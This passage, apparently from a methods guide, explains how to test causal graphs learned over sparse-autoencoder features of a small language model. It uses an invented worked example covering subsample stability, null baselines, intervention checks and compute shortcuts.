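| Absent | Absent | Confirmed | The algorithm missed a link, perhaps because of cancellation, copied features or too few prompts. |
| Absent | Absent | Not confirmed | There is no sign of a direct effect above the minimum, but a smaller one is possible. |

Without the intervention step, the test can't distinguish the first row from the second, or the third from the fourth. It can show at most that the dependence is real.

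### Reporting an invented graph

In this invented example, an analyst takes 16 features from each of layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of a small language model and records them on 300 exam questions. Edges can run only from earlier layers to later ones, which leaves 1,536 possible edges. PC returns 180 edges. The analyst has decided in advance to call an edge stable if it appears in at least 80 of 100 subsamples, each containing half the questions, and to count a direct effect if it is at least 0.1 standard deviations of the target feature.

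Of the 180 edges, 110 are stable. Shuffled data give an average of 0.5 stable edges, so chance explains almost none of the 110. A randomly initialised network gives 30, which suggests that the inputs and the architecture alone could account for some of them. Of the 110 edges, 101 are stable again on a second set of 300 exam questions but only 72 on 300 news articles, so the text source matters for roughly 30 edges.

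The average Jaccard index between the subsamples' graphs is 0.48. For two random graphs with k edges each among p possible pairs, the expected index is about k/(2p − k), which is 0.06 here. If the graphs had 1,000 edges instead of 180, chance alone would give 0.48. A fixed threshold, such as the tentative 0.8 of Méloux and colleagues, therefore means little unless the chance level is also reported.

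The analyst then measures the direct effect for every possible edge on new exam questions:

| Pairs of features | Number | Direct effect confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable on exam questions and news | 72 | 54 (75%) |
| Stable on exam questions only | 38 | 19 (50%) |
| In the graph but unstable | 70 | 21 (30%) |
| Not in the graph | 1,356 | 68 (5%) |

In this example, stable edges are much more likely to be causal than unstable or absent ones. But a quarter of the most stable edges have no direct effect above the minimum, and 68 of the 162 confirmed links aren't in the graph. The analyst can report 54 edges as causal links that are also stable dependencies in both kinds of text. For the other 18 edges in the first row, the analyst can claim only dependence.

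The published results should include a file with a row for every pair of features, including pairs the graph doesn't join. Each row should give the frequency of each direction, the frequency of an undirected edge, the frequencies under each generator change, and the estimated direct effect. Readers can then apply a different threshold. The analyst should report results from the retrained SAEs separately. If only 48 of the 64 features have a match in a new SAE, only about 62 of the 110 stable edges can be tested there, assuming the edges are spread evenly.

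### Where a cheaper version is enough

Resampling adds little to the compute needed to run the network, because every subsample can be drawn from the activations recorded in one pass over the prompts. It does require rerunning PC or another algorithm 100 times. Training new SAEs, including one for the random network, usually takes the most compute.

The interventions take little compute for a graph of this size. Only the 48 features in the first three layers can affect later ones, and each changed run measures the effects on all later features in the graph. With 100 prompts per source feature, measuring all 1,536 direct effects takes 4,800 changed runs and at most 4,800 unchanged ones. Someone who only wants the causal links among 64 features can therefore skip causal discovery and measure them. At this scale, the graph is useful because it covers combinations of features that single interventions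 miss.

With tens of thousands of features, it is no longer practical to measure every pair, but it is practical to measure a sample. Testing 50 edges from each group estimates the share of causal links in that group to within about 13 percentage points. This supports a statement about the group, such as "about 70% of the stable edges are causal", but doesn't show whether a particular edge outside the sample is causal.

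Other shortcuts depend on the claim:

- To choose candidates for later experiments, 20 subsamples of prompts and a few shuffles are enough. Twenty graphs already give 190 pairs for the average overlap, although a single edge's frequency then has a standard error of up to 11 percentage points.
- To claim a dependence, the analyst needs the nulls and at least one new text source, but no interventions.
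- To claim a causal link for a few named edges, it's best to go straight to interventions on new prompts from several templates.
- Retraining the SAE is unnecessary if the claim is explicitly about the features of one published SAE. It becomes necessary once the claim is about the network's own concepts.
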